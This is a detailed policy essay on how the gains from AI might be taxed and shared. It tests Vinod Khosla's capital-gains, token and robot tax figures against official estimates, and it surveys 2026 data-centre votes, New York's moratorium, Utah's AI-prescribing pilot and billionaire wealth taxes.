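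| UBI of $1,000 a month, paid for by a 15% sales tax (VAT) | 47.9% | 37.4% |

The public sample consisted of people who take paid online surveys, so small differences mean little. Support for UBI was still well ahead of opposition, at 30.3%, even though the question included a large tax that everyone would pay. Support might be higher if someone else paid. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of January 2020, 64% of Americans agreed that the very rich should contribute an extra share of their wealth each year to public programmes. The poll predates ChatGPT, and the question didn't mention AI or a basic income.

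More people favoured guaranteed jobs than guaranteed cash. This is awkward for both Musk and Khosla, who offer people an income in place of work. Voters who want the gains from AI shared may want them shared through jobs, and a government that tried to protect existing jobs could slow the AI adoption that Khosla wants to make politically possible.

The popular tax on AI's electricity, set at $50 per megawatt-hour, would also raise little. The economists expect AI to use 4% of American electricity in 2030. At today's consumption of roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, the tax would raise at most $8 billion a year, or about $30 per adult. The basic income in the same survey would cost more than $3 trillion a year.

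## Khosla's tax plan in numbers

Khosla wants investors to pay for most of the redistribution. In the Financial Times in June 2026, he proposed that after 2028 the United States tax capital gains at the same rates as wages, with exceptions for family farms and part of the profit on a family's own home. He expected this to raise about $400 billion a year. The money would first replace some of the income of people whose work AI affects. Anything left would refund the federal income tax of about 75 million Americans earning under $75,000.

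After 2030, Khosla would add a token tax on AI computing, charged per unit of text or data that models process, and a levy on revenue from robots that replace workers. He gives a rate of 20%, but his wording doesn't make clear whether it applies to both. He expects these taxes to raise $150 billion to $200 billion a year within five years. The government would also give everyone nearly free medical, teaching and legal expertise from AI. If AI disrupts enough jobs, he thinks the annual "kitty" could approach $1 trillion by the late 2030s. This money would also seed a sovereign wealth fund, like Norway's, to hold shares in AI companies on behalf of all Americans.

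Khosla's estimates add up to $600 billion at most, so at least $400 billion of the trillion has no stated source. He may be counting on capital gains and AI revenue to keep growing, which they probably would if he is right about AI.

### Who would stop paying income tax

Khosla had promised more in the spring. In February he wrote on X that equal rates "and a few other tweaks" could free the bottom 125 million taxpayers from income tax without losing revenue, TechSpot reports. One tweak was to end tax-free borrowing against investments that have risen in value. By March the idea had become a campaign promise that nobody earning under $100,000 would pay federal income tax from 2030. He presented it as a way to ease fear of job losses, according to City AM's *OpenAI investor calls for tax overhaul as AI reshapes jobs market*. Senator Maria Cantwell, who shared a panel with him that month, was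 doubtful, saying Congress is "a little better at the near term" (Fortune quotes both). Khosla also argued for a new tax code in *Refounding America*, which opens with almost the same sentence as the Financial Times article.

Gioino (2026) estimated in *Vinod Khosla thinks future presidential candidates should run on removing income tax* that people under $100,000 pay at most $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion in federal income tax. Even the lower figure is far too high, because it comes to about $8,100 for each of 123 million people, and a single person on $60,000 pays only about $5,000. In IRS figures for 2022, people with incomes under $100,000 filed three quarters of all returns and paid roughly an eighth of the tax. An eighth of the $2.6 trillion the income tax now raises is $325 billion. If equal rates really brought in $400 billion, they would more than cover that amount, and Khosla could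 have kept his March promise.

Khosla's June figures, by contrast, look too low. The lower half of filers, about 77 million returns with incomes up to roughly $50,000, paid a little over $60 billion in 2022. Those totals are close to Khosla's 75 million people and $75 billion, but his threshold is $75,000. Refunding everyone up to that level would probably cost about twice his $75 billion. His figures imply an average refund of $1,000 a year.

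Both versions also create a jump in tax at the $100,000 threshold. A single person whose salary rose from $99,000 to $101,000 would owe about $13,000 under the March plan. Congress could avoid this by exempting the first $100,000 of everybody's income, but then about 38 million better-off filers would get the tax cut too, which would cost very roughly another $300 billion to $500 billion a year.

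An income tax refund does nothing for people who owe no income tax. Gioino cites a Tax Policy Center estimate that 76 million households, or 40%, owed none for 2025. About 114 million owed some, so Khosla's 125 million must include many who already pay no income tax. Low earners often pay more in payroll tax than in income tax, and Khosla doesn't propose to cut payroll tax, which takes 7.65% of wages from the first dollar. On a salary of $40,000, payroll tax is $3,060 and income tax is about $2,600.

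### Why investors sell less when the tax goes up

The $400 billion is the weakest number in the plan because investors pay capital gains tax only when they sell. If an investor dies first, her heirs inherit the shares at their current value for tax purposes, and nobody ever pays income tax on the increase during her lifetime.

ITEP, a research group that favours higher taxes on the rich, puts the top federal rate at 23.8% for long-term gains and 40.8% for many other kinds of income. If shares that cost $20 are now worth $100, selling them leaves $81 to reinvest at the lower rate and $67 at the higher rate. If the owner expects to leave her money to her children in ten years, selling will leave them more only if the new investment grows about 2% a year faster than the old one, or 4% at the higher rate. Few investors can count on that, so the higher rate would lead more of them to keep their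 shares.

Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimates that the lower rates on capital gains and dividends will cost the government $252 billion in 2026, and that exempting gains at death will cost another $73 billion. These figures come from *JCT Projects Tax Expenditures Will Be $2.3T in 2026*, by the budget watchdog CRFB. Khosla's $400 billion is more than the two together, although his article mentions neither dividends nor the exemption at death. The Committee's figures also assume that investors keep selling as before. The US Treasury's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027* warns against reading such numbers as revenue forecasts, because people would sell less at ordinary rates and receipts might even fall.

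The Congressional Research Service's *Capital Gains Tax Options* (2026) gives a formula for the response:

gains sold after the change = gains sold before × e^(−b × change in tax rate)

Here b measures how strongly investors react. The Service, which does research for Congress, calculates how much a rise of 5 percentage points would bring in, assuming $1.387 trillion of long-term gains in 2025 and an average tax rate of 20%. The last column of the table extends the formula to a rise of 17 points, the gap between the two top rates.

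| Assumed response | b | Extra revenue from 5 points | Extra revenue from 17 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $69 billion | $236 billion |
| Research Service, middle estimate | 0.864 | $55 billion | $166 billion |
| Research Service, upper limit | 1.545 | $44 billion | $117 billion |
| Joint Committee on Taxation | 3.1 | $20 billion | $26 billion |

The figures in the last column are high estimates, because investors in lower tax brackets would face a smaller increase, but none reaches $400 billion. To raise that much, gains would have to be 1.7 times as large as in 2025 if investors didn't react at all, and 3.4 times as large at the Research Service's upper limit. On the Joint Committee's assumption, revenue peaks at a tax rate of about 32%, so ordinary top rates would be too high to raise the most money.

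The closest published estimate of Khosla's proposal, from the Tax Foundation, is lower still. *Tax Capital Gains and Dividends at Ordinary Income Tax Rates* finds that equal rates would reduce deficits by $137 billion over the ten years from 2027, or $75 billion after allowing for slower growth. Khosla expects almost three times that $137 billion every year. The Tax Foundation, which generally favours low tax rates, expects the government to lose revenue in the first few years while investors put off selling.

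The Congressional Research Service thinks the Joint Committee overstates how much investors respond to tax rates. Investors already sell about 61% of the gains that build up, so without any taxes or selling costs they could sell at most about two thirds more. The academic study that found the strongest response implies that they would sell more than four times as much, which is impossible. Older studies probably counted changes in when investors sell as changes in how much they sell. When Congress passed a higher rate in 1986 to take effect the next year, gains sold jumped from $171 billion to $324 billion and then fell to $144 billion. Something similar would probably happen if a candidate won the 2028 election on Khosla's plan.

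However, this ceiling depends on the 61% figure. Gioino cites research that found less than a fifth of households' gains since 1954 appeared on tax returns. Those gains probably include a lot from homes and retirement accounts, which the tax mostly doesn't cover. But if the true share is much below 61%, investors have more room to react than the Research Service allows for.

Khosla could get closer to his number by taxing gains at death. President Biden paired that change with a top rate of 39.6% in a 2024 budget proposal, because investors benefit much less from holding assets until death if the gains will be taxed then anyway. Without the change, a founder who never sells owes no tax on the gains. The same would be true of Musk if he never sold, although he told Beddoes that he expects to pay trillions in tax.

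### The case for a lower rate

The Tax Foundation makes a principled argument for taxing gains more lightly than wages, although Khosla writes that "no principled argument survives" when AI is raising the returns on capital. Companies pay tax on their profits before shareholders get anything. Out of $100 of profit, the 21% corporate tax takes $21. If the remaining $79 raises the share price and an investor sells, she pays another $19, for a total of about $40. That is close to the 40.8% top rate on wages. If gains were taxed at the same rate as wages, the total would be $53. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours small government, rejects outright the idea that the tax code favours capital over labour.

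The comparison applies only to investors who sell. Someone who keeps shares until death pays nothing beyond the corporate tax, which is a good reason to start by changing the tax rule that applies at death.

Khosla also argues that a lower rate made sense when there wasn't enough investment, but "we don't have that problem today", as he told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by Capital Brief. He may be too relaxed about this, because his own forecasts would require a great many robots and power stations. Still, the Tax Foundation's model suggests that equal rates would shrink the economy by only 0.1% in the long run.

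Equal rates would also raise far more in the economy Khosla predicts than in today's. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, describe a working paper in which the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner modelled AI's effect on the federal budget. Official projections show federal debt rising from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056. Debt rises by less in every AI scenario. In the scenario where workers lose their jobs and the gains go to those at the top, taxing that capital income at ordinary rates would bring the debt below its present share of GDP. This is probably the best support for the main part of Khosla's plan, although the money would arrive only after many people had lost their wages.

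### Taxing tokens and robots

At a rate of 20%, Khosla's $150 billion to $200 billion implies $750 billion to $1 trillion a year in taxable revenue from AI and robots. That is only 5% to 7% of the $15 trillion that Americans now earn from work. The tax base would be large enough if machines took over most of that work at today's wages, but Khosla expects machine labor to cost very little. If machines did $10 trillion worth of today's work for a tenth of the price, their owners would collect $1 trillion and owe $200 billion in tax. If the price then fell another tenfold, the tax would fall to $20 billion.

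A fixed charge per token has the opposite problem. If Congress set it at 20% of today's price and tokens then became 13 times cheaper, the tax would be 2.6 times the price of the token. Congress would have to keep lowering the charge, or it would drive customers away.

The tax also needs a definition of what it covers. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the American Action Forum, a conservative research group, asked, "What counts as one robot?" He had the same doubt about tokens. A factory arm, a self-driving lorry, a program that answers the phone and an ordinary spreadsheet can all replace a worker.

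In a framework published by Brookings, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood think a token tax can work when consumers pay it at the point of sale, like a sales tax. They would exempt businesses, because otherwise a law firm would pass its tax on to a manufacturer that had also paid the tax, and so on, until the final customer paid several layers of it. Their reasoning is sound, but the exemption would remove most of what Khosla wants to tax, since businesses do most of the replacing of workers.

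Gordon and Patel doubt that any special AI tax would raise enough money to change the path of the federal debt. A tax heavy enough to slow AI use would also lose part of its own base. Khosla partly concedes this when he writes that he is "not a fan of innovation taxes". If his reply to Musk is read as being about AI adoption, a token tax would be a small political obstacle of the kind he worries about, though voters might accept AI more readily if they saw it being taxed.

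Khosla justifies the tax on tokens and robots as a replacement for lost payroll tax, but it would raise too little. Payroll taxes raise roughly $1.7 trillion a year and pay for most of Social Security. If total wages fell by half, the government would lose about $850 billion in payroll tax, more than four times what Khosla expects from tokens and robots, and it would lose income tax as well. His $1 trillion would then mostly replace lost revenue. The plan may therefore be far from revenue neutral if wages fall as he forecasts, even if it is neutral at today's wages.

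### The Tax Foundation's objections

In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, Bunn and Muresiano (2026) of the Tax Foundation object to designing a tax system around a forecast. Their article appeared ten days before Khosla's, so they were criticising his spring proposal, along with several others. They argue that good tax policy means simple rules, low rates and few penalties for investment, whatever the technology. American employers made about 63 million hires in 2025 while a similar number of people left their jobs, and Bunn and Muresiano think a labour market with that much turnover can absorb a lot of change. AI might also give people a four-day week on full pay instead of unemployment.

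They add that the split of national income between labour and capital has stayed roughly stable over the last century. The labour share has now fallen to a record low, which makes that history less reassuring.

Their best objection is that it would be hard to decide which workers to pay for losing their jobs to AI. The United States already has a programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade, called Trade Adjustment Assistance, but few of those eligible use it, partly because it is hard to show that trade caused a particular layoff. Showing that AI caused one would be at least as hard, because companies in financial trouble, or with too many staff after the pandemic, have blamed AI for job cuts they might have made anyway. Khosla gives displaced workers first claim on his $400 billion without saying who would decide which of them qualify, and his June article doesn't answer the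 objection.

Bunn and Muresiano would improve ordinary unemployment insurance, which depends only on whether a person has lost a job. Khosla could adopt their proposal without giving up anything important. Representative Greg Casar's token tax bill avoids the problem in another way, by tying the tax rate to the national unemployment rate, as Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

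### About $2,900 each

If Khosla's tax plan raised $1 trillion a year and the government shared it equally among about 340 million Americans, each would receive roughly $2,900 a year. That is $245 a month, enough to buy groceries for one careful adult. Alternatively, the yearly sum would cover about two months' rent on a typical flat. Alaskans each received more than this yearly sum in 2022 from their oil dividend and an energy payment. A family of four would receive about $11,800 a year, close to what a single participant received each year in the OpenResearch trial.

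The table shows how far prices would have to fall over the 12 years to 2038 for $2,900 to buy what a larger income buys today.

| Income to match | Total fall in prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000, or $1,000 a month | 75% | 11% |
| $60,000, a good salary | 95% | 22% |
| $100,000 | 97% | 25% |

The worked example of Musk's deflation had prices falling by 7.6% a year, and Khosla's boldest forecast implies about 15%. After 12 years at 15%, $2,900 would buy what about $20,700 buys now. That is a basic income for someone living alone, and a family of four would have the equivalent of a comfortable $83,000. Khosla's kitty and his price forecast could therefore together support most people decently, but nearly all of that support would come from falling prices.

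Khosla's $1 trillion kitty and the predicted fall in prices may not both be possible, because the government collects taxes in dollars. Suppose output tripled by 2038 while prices fell by 15% a year. Total spending would drop from $30 trillion to about $13 trillion, and the kitty would take about 8% of national income instead of 3%. Company profits and share prices would probably have fallen in dollar terms too, so investors would pay less capital gains tax. Khosla would need either a much higher tax on capital or a smaller fall in prices.

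Khosla doesn't propose equal shares, and the payments would be larger if they went only to people who lost their work. If there were 20 million of them, each could receive $50,000 a year. But Khosla's 80% forecast would leave around 100 million of today's 160 million workers without full-time work, and they would get about $10,000 each. He hopes that 50 million Americans will have become "micro-entrepreneurs" by 2035, selling crafts and personal services while AI handles their accounts and marketing. That would raise the payment to the rest to about $19,000. The plan would therefore provide generous support if job losses are moderate, as most economists expect, but far less per person if they are as large as Khosla expects.

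These sums don't include the value of free expertise. Khosla thinks AI care, tutoring and legal aid could cost "just a few dollars per citizen", which is believable for the computing alone. At 0.04 cents for an answer to a hard science question, a dollar buys 2,500 answers. Doctors' pay is roughly $1,000 a year per American, so an AI that replaced doctors entirely would be worth about a third as much to the average person as the cash. Patients would still pay for scans, drugs, surgery and nursing.

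Khosla also expects the savings to make the whole economy deflationary by 2035, which is harder to believe. If doctors, teachers and lawyers together cost $1 trillion and AI did all their work for free, there would be a one-time fall of a little over 3% in the general price level.

### OpenAI's paper and Musk's cheques

OpenAI published similar ideas in April 2026 in a 13-page paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". It proposes shifting taxes from wages to company profits and capital gains, and raises the possibility of a levy on automated labour, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*. A public wealth fund, partly seeded by AI companies, would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper gives no corporate tax rate, so readers can't check its sums as they can Khosla's. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment,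 a foreign policy institute, called the paper cover for "regulatory nihilism", meaning that OpenAI floats big ideas to look responsible while it builds at full speed. OpenAI's agreement with Khosla is weaker evidence than it looks, since he is one of its investors.

OpenAI's paper improves on Khosla's plan in two ways. It raises concerns about payroll taxes, which he leaves out of his calculations. It also proposes that benefits expand automatically when job losses from AI reach a preset level. Workers would not have to wait for Congress to vote during a crisis, although officials would still have to measure how many jobs were lost to AI.

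The fund would be slow to help. If the government saved all $1 trillion a year from Khosla's taxes for ten years and paid out nothing, it would own about $10 trillion of shares, not counting investment gains. At the 3% return that Norway assumes for its fund, that would pay each American about $880 a year. At 10%, which an AI boom might make possible, it would pay about $2,900 a year, as much as sharing out the taxes directly, and the payments would continue without further taxes. OpenAI's idea that AI companies contribute would shorten the wait, particularly if they gave shares now, before those shares had gained most of their value.

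Musk has not said how large his Treasury cheques would be, but $60,000 a year for every American would cost about $20 trillion, two thirds of America's current GDP and 20 times the sum Khosla plans to distribute. Cheques that large would not be possible until robots greatly increase output. Khosla's tax on capital gains could fund payments from 2029, though on most estimates it would raise less than half of what he expects.

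## What voters and governments have done so far

Khosla's tax plan needs an act of Congress, and by December 2026 Congress had passed nothing like it. American voters and politicians had done more to decide where companies may build data centres and what AI may do for patients and children. Those decisions are relevant to Khosla's condition if it is read as being about the adoption of AI.

### Votes on data centres

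On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, towns and counties in ten states voted on 41 measures about data centres. Thirteen of the measures asked voters to support data centres, and voters rejected all 13. CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), wrongly described all 41 as restrictions on construction. The table groups the results from *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), an article in the elections encyclopedia Ballotpedia.

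| What voters decided on | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial bans | 17 | All passed |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | All passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | All passed |
| Advisory questions opposing data centres | 2 | All passed |
| Advisory questions supporting data centres | 7 | All failed |
| Rezoning and other approvals for particular sites | 6 | All failed |
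| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Failed |

The industry won only in Harwood. The other 40 results exaggerate how unpopular data centres are, because a town that welcomes one seldom holds a referendum about it. Nine of the 40 votes were advisory, including all seven in Illinois. But opposition extends beyond a few towns. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, cites an October poll in which 71% of people in Ohio favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres. Ohio already has more than 200 and held 21 of the 41 votes.

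According to Trapnell, voters worried about data centres' water and electricity use, the amount of land they take up, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on local grids. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds electricity bills and local control. Neither lists losing a job to AI. Khosla expects fear of AI to dominate the 2028 election, but these voters seem to have objected mainly to the local effects of data centres rather than to AI itself.

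The bans will probably do little to slow AI. A 50-megawatt data centre running all year uses about 0.44 terawatt-hours, so the extra electricity that the IEA expects data centres to need by 2030 would supply nearly 1,200 of them. If each of the 20 places that passed a ban or moratorium had kept out one such centre, together they would have blocked less than 2% of the increase. Many new sites are much larger than 50 megawatts, but a company that loses one site can usually look for another.

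A local refusal doesn't always stop a project, either. The board of Saline Township in Michigan voted against rezoning land for a huge data centre meant for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer sued, the township settled, and construction went ahead.

A ban by a whole state would be harder to avoid. So far, New York has come closest.

### New York

New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 to freeze data-centre permits for 12 months, as Dalban (2026) reports in *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause herself on 14 July, without waiting to negotiate the bill's details. CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* calls the pause the first in the country. The order covers data centres above 50 megawatts that don't yet have permits to start building, and exempts hospitals, research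 centres and educational institutions, according to Hughes (2026), in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*.

Hochul wants to use the year to write environmental standards and finish rules on how data centres must supply their own power. She also asked officials to consider a fund that would make developers pay towards the ageing grid, and said she would try to end the industry's sales tax exemptions in 2027. "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill," she said (quoted in King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). The pause therefore gives the state time to bargain over who pays for data centres. Her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, objected that the pause was too broad and would make New York less competitive. He said communities that want a data centre should be free to have one.

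The bill that Khosla described in March as a ban on AI medical and legal advice has done worse. Its state senate sponsor describes it more narrowly, as a measure against chatbots that pretend to have a professional licence (Gonzalez, 2026, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*). Khosla's description was closer to the text. An early version, included in New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025), would have stopped companies from letting a chatbot give "any medical or psychological advice". A company couldn't have escaped liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine. The law firm Dechert reads the senate bill as covering any substantive advice that licensing laws already forbid unlicensed people to give.

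Senators amended the bill in May to define which professions it covers. On 5 June they sent it back to the Rules Committee, and the legislature adjourned without voting on it. The bill had stalled in the same committee in June 2025, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). A new legislature takes office in January 2027, so supporters will have to start again.

Narrower limits have become law. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, and Nevada stopped companies from presenting chatbots as providers of mental health care. On 28 October 2026 Hochul signed a New York law banning "unsafe" companion chatbot features for users under 18, which takes effect in January. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that California has also passed rules to protect children from chatbots, while Congress has done little and President Trump has warned states not to regulate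 AI. These laws don't restrict most of the services Khosla expects AI to make abundant, since software for work such as accounting doesn't need companion features. The Illinois law is the exception, because therapy is one of the services he expects AI to make nearly free.

### Utah lets an AI prescribe

Utah, by contrast, passed a law in 2024 that lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules for a company that wants to test an AI service. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using an exemption under this law to let an AI issue initial prescriptions for mild to moderate acne.

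An adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. In 10 to 15 minutes the system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The subscription starts at $4.99 a month, which the company calls a discounted price. The AI can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin and refers patients who need anything else to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

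*Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) describes how supervision of the AI loosens in stages. Two doctors must separately approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For up to 500 patients after that, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews each case afterwards, at least once a week. In the last stage, doctors check a 10% sample each month, as well as every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician. To move up a stage, the system must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve in writing.

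The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so a doctor must review every case until at least 28 December. The safety targets are easier to meet than they sound. If none of 500 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 170. That test is reasonable for acne creams, whose dangers doctors know well, but it would be far too weak for heart medicine.

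The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the exemption to 12 months and says it isn't an endorsement. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. New York's bill also relied on liability, but would have discouraged companies from offering medical advice at all. Utah lets Nolla offer treatment and holds it responsible for the results.

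Doctors had already tried to stop an earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board sent a letter urging officials to suspend it immediately. The officials refused the next day, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) shows. They said a doctor was still approving every renewal and reminded the board that its role was advisory. In a footnote, they suggested that the members should have discussed their letter in a public meeting.

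This is close to what Khosla expects from established interests, although doctors with a financial interest in stopping a competitor can still be right about its dangers. The doctors lost in Utah because the legislature had given the decision to an office whose job is to test AI. That office's director told KSL patients face long waits, high prices and a shortage of workers. He also said members of the board had helped develop the acne pilot, so the officials seem to have learned something from the dispute.

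### Taxing billionaires

On the distribution reading, politics has to produce a tax, a payment or a share in ownership. The largest recent proposal in Congress came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna, whose district is in Silicon Valley. Their March 2026 bill, described in *Sanders and Khanna Introduce Legislation to Tax Billionaire Wealth* from Sanders' office, would tax the wealth of the country's 938 billionaires at 5% a year. In its first year it would pay $3,000 to each person in a household with an income of $150,000 or less. The rest of the revenue would go to health care, housing, childcare and teachers' pay.

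The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the tax would raise $4.4 trillion over ten years. In the first year, five percent of the billionaires' $8.2 trillion would be $410 billion, enough for about 137 million payments of $3,000. But well over half of Americans, more than 170 million people, live in households under the income limit, so the government would have to borrow to pay them all.

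Unlike Khosla's capital gains tax, a wealth tax would reach founders who never sell their shares. But the amount owed would depend on the share price on the day the shares are valued. Musk would have owed about $72 billion on his peak fortune and $35 billion six weeks later. Someone whose wealth is nearly all in company shares would also have to sell some each year to pay the tax, and would gradually lose voting power in the company. Supporters may see that as an advantage, since it would spread control as well as money.

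The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, The Center Square reported, and it will lapse in January 2027. Khanna has also called for an AI New Deal, named after Franklin Roosevelt's programme of the 1930s, but the proposal is far from becoming law. If it followed Roosevelt's example, it would offer public jobs, which more Americans supported than a basic income in the survey by Karger and colleagues.

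California's voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, by 52.8% to 47.2%. The health workers' union behind it expected it to raise $100 billion for health care and education. According to Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*, opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. They spent about $1 for every $265 the tax was expected to raise. The tax might have lost even without that spending, because the governor, Gavin Newsom, and the state's teachers' association also opposed it.

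Khosla also opposed it, arguing on X that the tax would drive away the state's most important taxpayers and leave California worse off. His worry is reasonable for a single state, since a billionaire who moves to Texas no longer pays California income tax. The argument is much weaker against a national tax like the one Sanders and Khanna propose, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live.

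Billionaires also paid for a counter-measure, Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets, business holdings and intellectual property. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) report in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* that they spent $159 million on it, while police and firefighters' unions promoted it as a way to protect pensions. It passed narrowly, and ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) describes future wealth taxes as much harder to enact. The union that backed the billionaire tax wants to try again in 2028.

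Khosla assumes that owners keep their wealth because democracy permits it. But Californians rejected a tax on that wealth, then made it harder to propose another. He could fairly answer that most Californians hadn't yet lost their jobs to AI, and that a vote in 2032 might go differently. But any later campaign for the tax will first have to overcome Proposition 42, and by then the tax's opponents may be far richer.

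The same voters who defeated Proposition 40 approved a tax on high incomes, according to Hwang, Yu and Kuang (2026), in *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures*. They seem more willing to tax what rich people earn in a year than what they own, which is good news for Khosla because his plan taxes yearly earnings. California also already taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages, as he wants the federal government to do.

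### Payments and public ownership

No American law yet taxes AI use or robots to pay people who lose their jobs. Representative Casar's token tax is still a bill. In June, the New York legislature passed a more modest measure that would make companies with more than 50 employees report each year how many jobs they had cut, added or left unfilled because of AI. Governor Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner have proposed national reporting of AI layoffs.

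Such reports would help with the problem Bunn and Muresiano raised of deciding who lost a job to AI, but they wouldn't solve it. The companies would make the estimates themselves, and one that feared a new tax might play down AI's part in its layoffs.

Under a 2025 tax law, the U.S. Treasury puts $1,000 into stock index funds for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. These "Trump accounts" resemble the public wealth fund in OpenAI's paper, but on a tiny scale. The children can't withdraw anything until they turn 18, so the oldest will get their money in 2043, seven years after Musk expects money to stop mattering. Even at a return of 10% a year, each deposit would grow to only about $5,600 in 18 years.

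With about 3.6 million births a year, the deposits will cost the Treasury roughly $14 billion. Sanders's office says the same law cut $1.1 trillion from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and from subsidised insurance under the Affordable Care Act. That is about 75 times what the law gives out in shares through the deposits, and it comes from the minimum level of services that Khosla wants to raise before AI disrupts jobs.

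In August 2025 the US government also took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, or about $26 per American. Most of that money was already due to Intel as grants. A president could start a sovereign wealth fund with those shares, but the purchase included no plan to pay citizens anything.

### Ireland and South Korea

Data centres use a larger share of electricity in Ireland than in the United States, and Ireland has restricted them more. They used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and for several years the grid operator has accepted almost no new ones around Dublin. Since December 2025, a company that wants to connect a new data centre has had to provide enough power generation or storage to match the centre's demand.

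Ireland has been saving part of the tax it collects from foreign companies, many of them American technology firms. A 2024 law set up the Future Ireland Fund, which receives 0.8% of GDP each year until 2035 to help pay for pensions, health care and other costs of an ageing population. The fund is an example of a state turning technology companies' profits into public wealth, and the government created it before any wave of job losses. However, it isn't a tax on AI, and it doesn't pay anyone a basic income. Most countries couldn't copy it, because it depends on foreign companies booking so much of their profit in Ireland, partly at the expense of other countries' tax revenue.

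South Korea has concentrated on growth. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires human oversight of AI in sensitive areas such as health care, but the government promised not to fine companies for at least the first year. The government has also set up a fund of 150 trillion won, roughly $100 billion, to invest in AI, chips and other industries over five years. Before he became president, Lee Jae-myung imagined a Korean Nvidia in which the public owned 30%. The fund is less generous. The public can buy into part of it, but that helps only people with savings to invest.

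The government is also paying residents of about ten rural counties 150,000 won a month, roughly $100, in a two-year basic income trial. The aim is to keep people from leaving the countryside, and the money doesn't depend on AI companies' profits.

### Resistance and redistribution

American politics has so far done more to restrain AI than to share its gains, though it has done little of either. The restraints are legally binding, but most apply to building sites, children and mental health, and they leave almost all office work untouched. Efforts to share the gains consist of bills, a defeated ballot measure and $1,000 for babies. If Khosla meant that politics must permit AI, his condition is largely met for now, though opposition to data centres is growing quickly. If he meant that politics must share the gains, it is far from met.

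This is partly because local bans are easier to win. A small town can keep out a data centre with a few thousand votes, and those voters get what they wanted straight away. A tax on billionaires needs a majority across a state or country, its opponents can spend hundreds of millions, and each voter's benefit is small or uncertain. People who feel AI is doing nothing for them may therefore vote to block data centres, even if they would prefer a share of the money.

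The two can also go together. Sanders wants both a national moratorium on data centres and a wealth tax. Hochul is using New York's pause to make developers pay more. Florida's legislature passed a bill to make data centres cover their own utility costs, Munis reports, and voters in Perry, Ohio, decided that developers who want certain tax breaks must give the town financial guarantees. In each case, companies need something from a government, so it can ask for something in return. Drago and Laine worry that people will lose this sort of leverage when their work is no longer needed, but they would still have some because data centres need land, water and grid connections.

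In return, they mostly get lower bills and a better grid. These benefits go to people who live near data centres or share a power network with them. A bookkeeper who lives elsewhere could lose her job to the AI those data centres run and receive nothing.

No government has shared enough of the gains from AI to test Khosla's idea that sharing them would make people accept it. Ireland saves tax revenue from technology companies in a fund and still restricts data centres, but this is weak evidence against him, because Ireland restricts them mainly for lack of power and the fund hasn't paid for anything yet. New York's pause on data centres, which ends in July 2027, may be more informative. If communities there accept data centres once developers pay for power and the grid, some of the resistance was about money, but if they still refuse, a share of the gains may not be enough to win their consent.
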